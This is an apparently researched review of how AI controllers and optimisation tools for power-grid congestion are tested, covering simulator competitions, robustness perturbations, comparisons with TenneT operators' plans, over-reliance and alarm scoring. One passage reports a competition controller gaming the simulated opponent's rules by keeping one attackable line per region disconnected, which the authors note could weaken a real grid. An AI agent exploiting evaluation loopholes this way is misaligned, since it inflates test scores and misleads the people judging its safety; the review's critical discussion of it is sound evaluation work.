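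Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulate each candidate action over ten minutes, assuming the controller takes no further action. They rule out candidates that end in a blackout and rank the rest with a formula that heavily penalises overloads. The penalty grows up to fourfold as a line approaches automatic disconnection. The formula also counts curtailment, spare capacity on the lines and, while the grid is uncongested, redispatch.

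This kind of calculation catches errors in the sign or size of an action's immediate effect, such as the mistake at Landesbergen in 2006. It can also catch a switching action that would cut off a customer, or a redispatch order that the generators cannot follow.

The Amsterdam controller shows how much difference checking may make. It includes OptimCVXPY, RTE's optimiser for generation and storage, which uses a simplified linear model of the grid. Run alone, the optimiser completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most failures came from infeasible redispatch. The optimiser was useful inside the controller, which simulates each action the optimiser proposes before taking it. Removing the optimiser reduced the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631. The controller has many other parts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to checking alone.

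A proposal can pass the check and still overload a line if the forecast is inaccurate. Suppose a line's flow rises in proportion to the output of a nearby wind park. At the forecast 180 MW, the action leaves the line at 96% loading. If the park produces 200 MW, the loading is 107%. Unexpected faults can also cause overloads, but the simulations of Krame Kadurha and colleagues leave them out. Evaluators could repeat the check with high and low forecasts and with each likely fault, though this would take more computing time.

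An inaccurate grid model is another source of error. If the model has a busbar switch closed when it is really open, every calculated flow nearby may be wrong. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of model errors and measurement errors. It tests a learned controller that curtails power on a local distribution grid with few sensors, using a real grid's layout and synthetic future scenarios. With an accurate model, the controller reduced the total size of the limit violations by 98.9%, and measurement noise barely changed this. Errors in the grid model reduced its performance more, although it still relieved most violations.

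The 98.9% is a total, so the remainder could be many tiny violations or one serious one. The ranking of the two errors may not hold on a high-voltage grid, but it suggests that developers who test only with noisy measurements could overestimate how well their agent will work.

A check that looks only at line loading also leaves out voltage and stability, so it would miss a failure like the Iberian blackout of 2025. Developers can add voltage limits to the check fairly easily, because a power-flow calculation already produces voltages for a settled grid. Checking the seconds after a fault requires a dynamic simulation. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for dynamic studies, records the highest and lowest voltage after a fault, whether the grid returns to a stable state, and a severity score between 0 and 1. Because the score adds up voltage violations over time and averages them across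 the grid, a severe local problem could barely affect it. This is a good reason to report the highest and lowest voltages alongside the score.

An action that is safe now can cause trouble later. Because the competition imposes a 15-minute wait between changes to the same equipment, a split that relieves a line at 17:00 may prevent a more important change at 17:10. Lehna and colleagues also found that active agents usually had many substations reconfigured when they failed, which suggests that steps that look harmless individually may together make the grid fragile.

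Looking further ahead helps somewhat. When a line was overloaded, the Amsterdam controller extended its simulation from ten to 40 minutes and looked for an action that would keep the grid running longer. This raised the number of completed weeks from 688 to 706. The researchers also trained models to predict survival over about three to 17 hours, but these scored only 0.57 to 0.61 at ranking candidate actions, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. These models would have been a poor substitute for simulating the later hours.

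### Robustness and resilience

An agent's measurements can be wrong because a sensor fails or an attacker alters them. In a 2025 paper on defining robustness and resilience, Timothy Tjhay, Ricardo Bessa and Jose Paulos devised a way to test agents against both, using reinforcement learning agents in Grid2Op. The paper appears in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's list of AI4REALNET's results.

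Their method adds a second program, called a perturbation agent, which changes the observation that the first agent receives but leaves the grid itself alone. An agent is robust if its choices and its reward change little under the disturbance. It is resilient if its performance recovers after falling. In their simplest form, measures of these properties could look like this:

- stability = the share of observations for which the agent chooses the same action with and without the disturbance
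- reward impact = (R − R′) / R, where R is the normal total reward and R′ is the total with the disturbance
- recovery = (R<sub>after</sub> − R<sub>low</sub>) / (R<sub>before</sub> − R<sub>low</sub>), using the reward per hour before the disturbance, at its lowest point and after a fixed time

For example, an agent may earn 100 points an hour until false readings reduce this to 60. If two hours later it earns 90 points an hour, it has recovered 30 of the 40 points lost, or 75%. A recovery figure needs a time limit, because recovering 75% in two hours is much better than doing so in two days.

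Changing only the agent's observations lets evaluators separate its mistakes from the difficulty of running the grid. Suppose a line is at 99% loading and the perturbation agent changes the reading to 92%. An agent that acts only above 97% does nothing, and the line soon overloads. It would have acted on the correct reading, so the false reading caused the failure. By contrast, when a competition opponent disconnects a line, the grid itself becomes harder to run, and even a perfect operator might fail to keep it running.

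This separation lasts only until the agent's choices differ. After that, the disturbed and undisturbed runs have different topologies, so comparing their actions step by step means little. Evaluators should therefore calculate stability by giving the agent the correct and altered versions of the same observation, and use complete runs to measure reward and recovery.

None of these measures can replace the security measures. Stability is perfect for an agent that never acts, and it falls when noise makes an agent switch to an equally good action. Reward impact misses anything the reward leaves out, such as N-1 breaches. Recovery can look excellent even if the initial drop included a blackout, so evaluators should also report the lowest point.

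### AI4REALNET's protocol and results from 2026

AI4REALNET includes robustness tests in a much larger evaluation protocol. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across electricity, railways and air traffic control. Perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the protocol measures resilience by the recovery afterwards. Other indicators cover efficiency, scalability and how people work with the software, which the project studies in sessions with operators. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns, which are to produce all of the project's results.

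With 62 indicators, a single good score is less likely to hide a weakness, but someone still has to decide which failures are disqualifying. If the evaluators averaged the indicators, good usability could compensate for harmful actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues have a regulatory officer separately assess the final decision against indicators of trustworthiness. They also want continuous monitoring of the agent's behaviour, because a test before use cannot cover every later change in the grid.

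The protocol's software is still being developed. According to LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET currently focuses on congestion, with voltage control and dynamic security planned for later. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, also titled *AINETUS*, lists functions that predict an agent's failures and estimate uncertainty, and schedules the integration of the components on a computer at RTE for April 2026. AI4REALNET runs until March 2027. In May 2026, CORDIS listed the protocol among the project's results but no report from either validation campaign.

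In the competition, the Amsterdam controller completed 184 of 208 weeks in the validation phase and 189 of 208 in the final test, which used scenarios the researchers had not seen. They had run 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the validation weeks, so some overfitting would not have been surprising, but the completion rate did not drop in the final test. The controller failed in 9% of the final test weeks, though with only 208 weeks the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 14%.

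The competition score fell from 72.93 to 64.39 while completions rose, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not yet found out why. Operating cost, including the cost of blackouts, makes up 80% of the score, and the use of renewable energy makes up the other 20%.

The controller also exploits the rules for the competition's opponent, which can attack 22 of the 186 lines, divided among three regions. The opponent cancels its attack in a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loadings permit. Over the 764 weeks, it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers turned this tactic off.

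A storm can hit a region even if one of its lines is already out. Disconnecting three lines removes alternative routes for power, and the controller does this without a simulation check, so the tactic could make a real grid more vulnerable. The researchers describe the attack counts as a measure of exposure, not of how well the controller withstands attacks. The controller completed 92% of the weeks with the tactic and 89% (679 weeks) without it, so most of its success does not depend on the loophole.

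The same rule distorts the baselines. A program that only reconnects lost lines completed 92 weeks, while one that does nothing completed 152. Reconnecting a line is usually sensible, but here it allowed the opponent to attack again, and attacks rose from 1,226 to 3,513. Calculating N-1 loadings throughout each run would show whether an agent with a high completion rate also kept the grid secure. A final test against an opponent with different rules would show whether the agent had learned to handle faults or only to avoid the original opponent's attacks.

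## Comparing computed plans with operators' plans on the Dutch grid

The simulator competitions have no human baseline, but TenneT has compared computed plans with its operators' usual plans on real data from the Dutch grid. The computed plans come from GridOptions, an optimisation tool that does not learn from operators. The comparison can therefore show whether the tool produces better plans than the operators, but not how well a program can imitate operators.

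*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the tool, which TenneT developed with Artelys and Delft University of Technology. It covers nine controllable substations on part of the 110 kV grid. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Toplogical Remedial Actions in Power Grids using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Groeneveld, 2024), a master's thesis written at TenneT, places these substations in the northern provinces of Groningen and Drenthe. Each evening, operators check the next day's forecasts for overloads, and they can wait about an hour for the tool's results. A plan gives the topology for every time step of the coming day. The tool can only reconfigure substations, with at most three busbar couplers (the switches that join busbars) open at once. It cannot switch lines or order redispatch.

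### From a forecast to 20 or 30 plans

The tool works in five steps:

1. It calculates the N-0 and N-1 loadings of every permitted topology at every time step. For speed it uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and voltage differences.
2. It keeps a smaller set of topologies that stay within limits for a long time. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then looks for the time step with the fewest picks so far, adds the longest-lasting topology available there, and repeats.
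3. It links these topologies into plans for the whole day. Moving from one time step to the next has a cost that depends on loading and switching, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequences. The tool repeats this with many randomly sampled weights for the different costs, and adds plans that keep one topology all day.
4. It chooses 20 to 30 varied plans. To do so, it groups plans by the substations they change. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and several with the fewest switching times.
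5. It checks these plans with full (AC) N-0 and N-1 calculations in the simulator that operators already use, and displays the results.

In the first deployment, TenneT ran only the last step every day, on a fixed shortlist of plans.

An invented example shows what the weights in step 3 do. A day has three periods, and the grid starts in its normal topology. The highest line loadings in the three periods would be 80%, 99% and 82% in the normal topology, and 88%, 80% and 90% with one busbar split. A plan's score is the sum of its loadings plus a fixed penalty for each change of topology, and lower is better.

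| Plan | Sum of loadings | Changes | Cost at 5 per change | Cost at 10 | Cost at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal topology all day | 261 | 0 | 261 | 261 | **261** |
| Split in the second period only | 242 | 2 | **252** | 262 | 272 |
| Split from the second period on | 250 | 1 | 255 | **260** | 265 |

Each plan has the lowest total at one of the three switching penalties, so an operator who sees all three plans can choose between lower loadings and less switching. The example also shows a weakness of adding up loadings. With a penalty of 15 per change, the plan with the lowest total reaches 99% in one period, although a single change would keep the whole day at or below 90%. Sampling can also miss good plans, because it is optimal only in the limit of many samples, as Viebahn and colleagues note.

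### The reported improvement

Simple plans, which change few substations at few times, often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20% compared with taking no topology action. A reduction of that size would bring a line at 115% down to between 92% and about 104%, which may not remove the overload. On the one day the paper shows in detail, reconfiguring two substations in the morning removed the N-1 overloads at all but one time step.

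Viebahn and colleagues also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but they do not give the size of the improvement, the number of days compared, or a description of the operators' plans. A plan that operators often consider may also differ from the one they would have chosen for a given day's forecast. The researchers promised an analysis of many congested days in a separate article, which does not seem to have appeared.

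The claim is plausible because the tool examines far more topologies than a person could. But the team that made the comparison also built the tool, and nobody else can check the result without the data. There is also no evidence of how operators handle the tool's mistakes, because the user study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), included no case in which the tool's plan was poor.

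### Useful plans that an evolutionary search missed

A plan can beat the operators' usual choice and still be far from the best available. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) calculated all the best plans for one highly congested day on TenneT's grid to find out how much a search can miss.

They judged each plan on four objectives, all of which should be as low as possible:

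- the highest N-1 loading during the day
- the largest number of busbar couplers open at once
- the number of times the topology changes
- the number of hours spent away from the reference topology, in which all couplers are closed

A plan is on the Pareto front if no other plan is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one, so the front contains all the sensible trade-offs.

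Roughly 20,000 to 39,000 topologies were available in each hour, which gives about 10<sup>106</sup> possible plans for the day. To reduce this number, the researchers treated consecutive hours with the same topology as a block. A 24-hour day contains only 300 possible blocks, from single hours to the whole day. The day's highest loading is the highest loading in any of its blocks, so the algorithm can find the best topology for each block separately. With at most five changes of topology, there are 44,552 ways to divide the day into blocks. Combining these with the possible limits on open couplers and the choice of blocks that use the reference topology gives about 3.3 million cases, which is few enough for a computer to check them all.

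The researchers then ran an evolutionary search on the same data. This kind of search starts with a varied set of plans, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the better ones.

| | Exact enumeration | Best evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs found on the Pareto front | 83 | 9 |
| Plans that achieve them | about 164 million | 23 |
| Any plan with N-1 loading below 100%? | Yes | No |
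| Computing time after the power-flow calculations | Under 3 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the reference topology, the N-1 loading reached 144% that day. The enumeration found plans that stayed below 100% with a single topology change, and others that did so with at most two couplers open. A plan with five changes and three open couplers reduced the highest loading to about 80%. All the plans below 100% kept the grid out of the reference topology for the whole day. The evolutionary search found none of the plans on the front that did this, probably because combining and altering ordinary plans rarely produces one.

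Groeneveld's earlier thesis tested six evolutionary algorithms on the same problem and concluded that one scored high on every measure. The later result shows that similar methods may all miss the same plans, so a good score among them is weak evidence. Comparing a tool only with operators' usual plans carries the same risk.

The phrase "a single change" also understates the switching involved. Groeneveld and colleagues count how many times the topology changes, not how many switches move, so one change can involve several substations. They also leave out the switching required to reach the first topology before the day begins. TenneT wants to minimise the number of busbar operations between successive topologies, but the enumeration method cannot yet include that objective.

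The study covers a single day, assumes that the forecast is correct and uses only the DC approximation. Results from another tool suggest that the approximation matters a great deal. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes an optimiser from Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany. On one of its two test grids, only 16.9% of the topologies that looked promising in the DC approximation passed the full check. About a quarter failed because, in the full calculation, the overloads did not improve or the number of critical lines rose. Many others failed because the calculation found no solution. Some of the 83 trade-offs on the Dutch grid may also disappear in a full calculation.

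Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their plans with GridOptions or with operators' plans. Their method could still improve such a comparison by showing how much better any plan could have been. Suppose an operator's plan reaches 104% with one topology change and two open couplers. If the front contains a plan that reaches 97% and is no worse on the other objectives, the operator missed an improvement of seven percentage points. The same test applies to a tool's plan.

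### Replaying past days

A replay gives a tool the data from a past day and calculates what the tool's plan would have achieved. The result depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. In the 71-day German replay by Donkiewicz and colleagues, the baseline was an unchanged topology, although operators already use topology actions. Operators may therefore already achieve some of the 7% reduction in redispatch, and the researchers say that the result does not establish savings over current practice.

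Donkiewicz and colleagues found that the cheapest solution can increase the volume of redispatch, for example when a topology change moves congestion to a region where relieving it costs less. A comparison by volume could therefore count a cheaper plan as a failure. German law requires grid companies to minimise cost in this process, so cost is the better measure there.

A replay can also reward a plan for fitting a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Viebahn and colleagues describe day-ahead data as "usually flawed" and list scoring the plans on real-time snapshots as future work. The following invented figures show how much this could change the result:

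| Plan | Highest N-1 loading with forecast data | Highest N-1 loading with actual data |
|---|---|---|
| No topology action | 118% | 109% |
| Operator's plan | 99% | 96% |
| Tool's plan | 91% | 103% |
| Best plan in hindsight | 97% | 90% |

The tool's plan is eight points better than the operator's on the forecast, but seven points worse on the actual day. A plan's regret is the gap between it and the best plan in hindsight, which here is 13 points for the tool and six for the operator. Exact enumeration on the actual data could find that best plan, though neither the operator nor the tool could have been expected to find it the evening before.

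Small differences in forecast overload between plans may not be meaningful. On one of Elia's test grids, the best plan reduced the total N-1 overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. A simpler plan, which disconnected two lines and split no substations, reduced it to 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues point out that the 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and that operators would probably prefer the simpler plan. An evaluator who ranked the plans by overload alone would count the operators' preference as a mistake.

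Evaluators need to correct recorded generation data before using it, because it already reflects any redispatch or curtailment that operators ordered on the day. If operators curtailed a solar park at noon, a replay with the recorded output makes every plan look safer at noon than it would have been. Evaluators should restore the output the park would have had, then calculate how much redispatch or curtailment each plan would have needed.

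Evaluators also need to compare plans over many days. Suppose the tool's plans are on average three points better than the operators', and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. After 25 days, the standard error is 10/√25, or two points, so the true average could plausibly be from one point worse to seven points better. After 100 days, the range narrows to between one and five points better. These ranges assume the days are independent, so 100 days spread over a year are more informative than 100 consecutive ones. Evaluators should choose the days before they see any results.

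### A fair comparison

The operator and the tool should work from the same forecast, including any updates, and have the same deadline. The time available differs between companies. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, operators in Germany take about 45 minutes to plan the topology, while those in Belgium aim for less than 30. A tool that needs an hour would miss both deadlines.

Operators may also prefer not to commit to a plan the evening before. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators in TenneT's control room to think aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on how uncertain the forecast was and how much time remained. An operator might prepare two plans and wait for the morning forecast, while GridOptions fixes a topology for every time step. Evaluators should record such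 conditional plans and let both the operators and GridOptions revise their choices at the same times, so that sensible waiting isn't counted as a failure to act.

Operators should write down their plans before they see the tool's. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that operators devised all remedial actions themselves before they had GridOptions. Plans they have made since then may include ideas learned from the tool, which would make the two sets of plans more alike than if operators had never used it. For an independent baseline, evaluators could use older records or plans from operators who have not worked with the tool.

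The operator and the tool should have the same actions available. If only the operator can order redispatch, the operator may remove more congestion but at a much higher cost. Limiting both to substation reconfiguration tests which is better at searching for plans. A second comparison could let operators use all their normal options and have evaluators add redispatch to each plan as needed. This would show whether the tool saves money in practice. The rules should also cover practical limits, such as switches that cannot be operated remotely. The first version of GridOptions marks these switches but does not exclude them from its plans.

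Operators should record why they chose each plan and which alternatives they rejected. Operators who did not work on that day's plan should then review it and the computed plan without knowing where either came from. The two plans should be presented in random order, in the same format and with the same calculations. Reviewers can say whether they would carry out each plan, which they prefer and why. At least two people should review each pair, because their disagreements show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

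Blinding will sometimes fail, because a substation split into three parts looks computer-generated and reviewers in a small team may recognise a colleague's habits. Evaluators can ask reviewers to guess the source of each plan and check whether their preferences stay the same when they guess wrong. Reviewers should also give their verdict before they learn what happened on the day, since a reasonable plan can turn out badly.

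### What disagreement can mean

Different plans are often equally good. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, about 164 million plans shared 83 trade-offs among the four objectives, an average of nearly two million plans per trade-off. A tool could therefore match the best operator on all four objectives and almost never choose the same plan.

When the tool's plan is better, it may be because the tool tests combinations that a person would dismiss. On Elia's other test grid, no single split or disconnection resolved the congestion, but combining two splits cut the total N-1 overload from 1,269 MW to 163 MW.

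The tool's plan may also be worse because its calculation left something out. To save time, some optimisers check only the faults that look dangerous at the start. Donkiewicz and colleagues report a case in which another method omitted a fault that became critical after the switching, and only the final check revealed the N-1 breach. Calculating both plans in full, with every fault on the grid company's list, should identify such errors.

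Knowledge that the model lacks is harder to detect, because the tool's plan can still pass every calculation. *InnOpTEM* (Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the German project behind the 71-day replay, concludes that operators would still have to check busbar faults, short-circuit currents and flows shifted into lower-voltage grids. One plan from that project opened two busbar couplers and reduced the two highest N-1 loadings from 132% and 130% to 107% and 110%. Together with redispatch, it cut the calculated cost by about 20% compared with redispatch alone. After a fault, however, the voltage difference across the open couplers could reach 14.2 kV, close to the study's limit of 15 kV. The project still required an operator to assess the plan before anyone carried it out. An operator who rejected it might be overcautious or might know of a constraint missing from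 the model.

Researchers can turn some of this knowledge into rules by asking operators for their reasons. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented proposed topologies to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for optimisers, such as safe voltage angles and coordination with neighbouring grids.

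Evaluators could use the same method to investigate individual disagreements. Suppose an operator rejects the tool's plan because they consider a breaker unreliable. The evaluators check the maintenance record and, if the breaker is faulty, bar the tool from using it and rerun the search. If the tool then finds a plan as good as the operator's, that would show that the original problem was missing information rather than poor search. If the breaker is sound, the tool's original plan may have been the better one.

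## Testing operators and AI advice together

An agent's plan affects the grid only after an operator has read it and decided whether to use it. Testing the agent alone or comparing its plans with operators' plans doesn't measure that decision. To measure it, evaluators have to observe operators working with the agent's advice, including when the advice is wrong.

### How a good agent and a good operator can do badly together

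Suppose 5% of an agent's advice is wrong and operators accept 40% of the wrong advice. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 are wrong, and operators reject 30 of these and act on the other 20. So 2% of all advice (0.05 × 0.40) is both wrong and accepted.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how well operators decide without advice. Suppose an operator working alone chooses badly in 3% of situations and also rejects 10% of the right advice. The operator then rejects 125 pieces of advice (30 wrong and 95 right), decides alone in those cases, and makes a bad choice in about four of them.

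| | Bad decisions per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 |
| Operator alone | 30 |
| Together, if the operator accepts 40% of wrong advice | 24 |
| Together, if the operator accepts 80% of wrong advice | 43 |

In the last row, the operator would have done better without the agent. The true figures for the operator and agent together would probably be worse than these, because situations that mislead the agent are often hard for people too.

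Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and operators can become more prone to it as an agent gets more accurate. Suppose 5% of an agent's advice is wrong and operators accept 40% of that wrong advice, so that 2% of all advice is both wrong and accepted. If developers halve the share of wrong advice to 2.5%, operators may check less because they rarely see an error, and accept 80% of the wrong advice. The share of all advice that is both wrong and accepted would still be 2%.

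Under-reliance is rejecting advice that would have helped. According to CORDIS's description of another EU energy project, AI is used only to a limited extent in grid operation because planners and operators are reluctant to adopt methods they cannot fully understand or trust. The project gives this as its motivation, not as a measured result. Rejecting correct advice does no harm if the operator's own plan is equally good, so evaluators should count only rejections that led to a worse result.

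Advice can also overload operators, because every proposal and warning takes time to read. Too little involvement is a problem too. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators who supervise a reliable system stop following the grid closely. When they suddenly have to take over, they don't know what the problem is or where. Operators lose skills over months or years, so a short test cannot detect the loss.

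Asking operators to check every plan thoroughly reduces over-reliance but adds to their workload. GridOptions instead shows several plans with the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this limits both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the operator has to weigh options rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation. This is plausible, but an operator in a hurry could still take the first plan on the list, and TenneT's user study did not test for that.

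### The GridOptions user study

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. The researchers ran the sessions in the control room with one operator at a time.

In the first wave, each of the eight operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 sub-tasks. The researchers noted whether the operator completed each sub-task alone, completed it with help, or failed. They chose three of the eight for a second wave, two because their results were excellent and one because that operator had done less well. The researchers recorded these three working freely on a few broader tasks, then gave them standard questionnaires on workload and usability.

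| Measure | Mean score, 0 to 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the designers' expected way of working | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four of the eight operators completed every sub-task without help. Two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and the other two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a sub-task, which is good evidence that the operators can navigate the tool. They rated its usability least favourably on how well integrated it is, at 3 to 4 out of 5.

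The workload score is less informative. Every operator's score was 0, the lowest the scale allows, which could mean either that the tool is undemanding or that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. A few tasks in a prepared session are also very different from an evening with several overloads.

The trust score measures an attitude. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they were positive about AI's potential to support their work. A higher score would be better only if the tool were reliable enough to justify it. The questionnaire does not measure how well operators detect bad plans, so an operator with a trust score of 69 might catch all of them or none.

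The study's biggest gap is that it never gave operators a poor plan, so it cannot show whether they would notice one. It also did not test them under high workload, and they made too few mistakes for the researchers to see how they recover. Viebahn and colleagues list all three as subjects for further tests. No operators did the same tasks without the tool, so the scores don't show that it improves decisions.

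The recordings suggest where a bad plan might go unnoticed. The researchers divided normal use into 20 steps, the last two of which are opening a substation drawing and reading the exact switching actions from it. Operators sometimes skipped these two steps because they already knew the actions. This saves time when the plan is sound, but an operator who skips the drawing could miss a single unexpected switching action. The three operators also used the tool in almost the same way, so they might all overlook the same error.

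### Alarms and the attention budget

If an agent warned operators when it was likely to fail, they could focus their checking on those cases. RTE's 2021 L2RPN competition tested whether agents could give such warnings. Agents ran a simulated grid in Grid2Op for 24 separate weeks. When an agent had low confidence in its actions, it could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, Marot and colleagues modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses one point, and an agent with less than one point cannot send an alarm. The budget recovers by 1.5 points a day, to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget can therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait 16 hours before it can send another.

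The researchers considered 35 minutes the ideal warning time, since an operator needs time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm counts if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid fails. The paper gives this rule for the alarm score S:

- If the grid survives the week, S = 100.
- If the grid fails m minutes after a valid alarm, S = 100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) × F, where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not.
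- If the grid fails without a valid alarm, S = −200.

An alarm raised 45 minutes ahead for the wrong area should score 100 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 40, but the published score for such an alarm is 56. This and the other published scores fit a version of the rule that squares the fraction, which penalizes poor timing less. The alarm score made up 30% of the final score, and operating cost made up the other 70%.

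| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one point of attention budget | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

These agents did much better than chance. An agent that sent an alarm every 16 hours, regardless of the grid's state, would give valid warning of only about 5% of failures, because each alarm covers 50 minutes out of 960. But with only eight failures each, the difference between the two agents' warning rates is little evidence that one warns better than the other.

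They were much worse at locating the problem. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, fewer than the three expected from guessing. An operator responding to any of the other eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent is trustworthy enough yet.

Most of the alarms were not followed by a failure. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, which is roughly 83 alarms, and gave valid warning of five failures. The runner-up sent about 106 and gave valid warning of four. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the agent could have been in real difficulty before it resolved the problem. But the score penalises unnecessary alarms only indirectly, when they leave too little budget for a necessary one.

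No operator took part in the competition, so an alarm used up budget without changing the course of the simulated week. The results show how well agents predict their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented those failures with 35 minutes' notice.

### False and missed alarms

An alarm is false if the agent would have coped without help. It is missed if the grid fails and no alarm came early enough to be useful. Most alarm systems estimate the probability of failure and send an alarm above some threshold, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. In this invented example, an agent runs a grid for 1,000 hours and would fail ten times without help:

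| Alarm threshold | Failures with a warning | Missed alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 90 | 91% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 20 | 74% |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 3 | 43% |

If operators spend 20 minutes on each alarm, the lowest threshold takes 33 hours of their time and the highest a little over two. The five extra warnings may be worth that time if operators investigate every alarm properly, but they may stop doing so if they find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. A correct alarm would then be no more useful than no alarm. Evaluators can find the best threshold only by testing how people respond.

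The right alarm rule also depends on the agent. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule, which sends an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded, with two agents. Neither agent completed any of 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave valid warning of 14 failures with an agent that did nothing, but only ten with a more capable agent that searched for remedies by simulation. The capable agent solved many of the overloads itself, so the rule used the attention budget on unnecessary alarms.

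The researchers then extended the rule to simulate the loss of lines the opponent could attack. This raised the number of valid warnings from 14 to 21 for the agent that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for the capable agent. Some failures follow the loss of a line so quickly that an alarm has to come before the line is lost. An improved agent needs a new alarm test because its remaining failures may be harder to predict.

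The competition's winner avoided some false alarms by exploring sequences of up to four actions and sending an alarm only if it expected no sequence to relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads as they appeared. It also used a learned model that could trigger an alarm above a 70% threshold, which improved its alarm score by a few points on the validation scenarios.

RTE's 2023 contest with the Île-de-France region also scored agents' warnings. In *Building smarter grids with AI*, Bessa (2025) presents failure prediction as one of AI4REALNET's highlights and credits it to Lehna and co-authors. Their best model was 87% accurate. If it were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe states, it would wrongly flag 13% of safe five-minute steps, or about 37 a day. That is 25 times what the 2021 attention budget allows, although grouping consecutive warnings into one alarm would reduce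 the number. LF Energy still lists "smart alarm management" among the planned uses of AINETUS, an offshoot of AI4REALNET.

### Watching operators at TenneT

Realistic tests need to reproduce the conditions in which operators make decisions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis by Koster (2025), describes these conditions in TenneT's control room for the 150 kV and 110 kV grid. Koster observed eight operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. Security rules prohibited photographs, and Koster had to wait for quiet moments to ask questions.

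In one incident, an operator had to deal with misleading data. A line reached 110% loading although the forecast showed no congestion. The operator prepared a backup plan and waited. At 120%, alarms confirmed the problem, and the operator tested two switching options in the simulation tool, but neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, so the operator isolated part of the grid. This relieved the line but left that part without N-1 security. The operator then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution, and only afterwards found that the cause was a facility producing 70 MW after declaring an output of 0 MW.

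GridOptions draws on the same forecasts, so its plans for that day would not have addressed this overload. The operator dealt with it by comparing several sources, including live measurements. Koster found that such cross-checking is routine, partly because operators are responsible for the outcome. Forecasts arrive only every one to three hours and don't show why a problem will occur. But cross-checking takes time, and during a congestion event operators concentrated entirely on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only the bars showing line loadings. This suggests that they are least likely to check advice thoroughly during congestion.

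Koster then designed an interface that let operators steer the optimisation by fixing the configuration of a substation, limiting a search to one region or setting a maximum calculation time. Operators could also follow several plans on a timeline and see which still worked as the forecast changed. In the later paper, Koster and colleagues adapt this cooperation to the time available. Close to real time, the operator narrows the search to get one plan quickly. For later the same day, the operator works with the tool to develop a series of backup plans. A day ahead, they explore different weather forecasts without committing to a plan.

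Operators have not tested this design. Koster reviewed the mock-up in two 60-minute online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher and control-room expert and the other with the tool's lead engineer. Both considered it feasible and relevant. Staff shortages made it impractical to involve active operators, and Koster also thought testing a mock-up with them would be more useful once more of the underlying tools existed.

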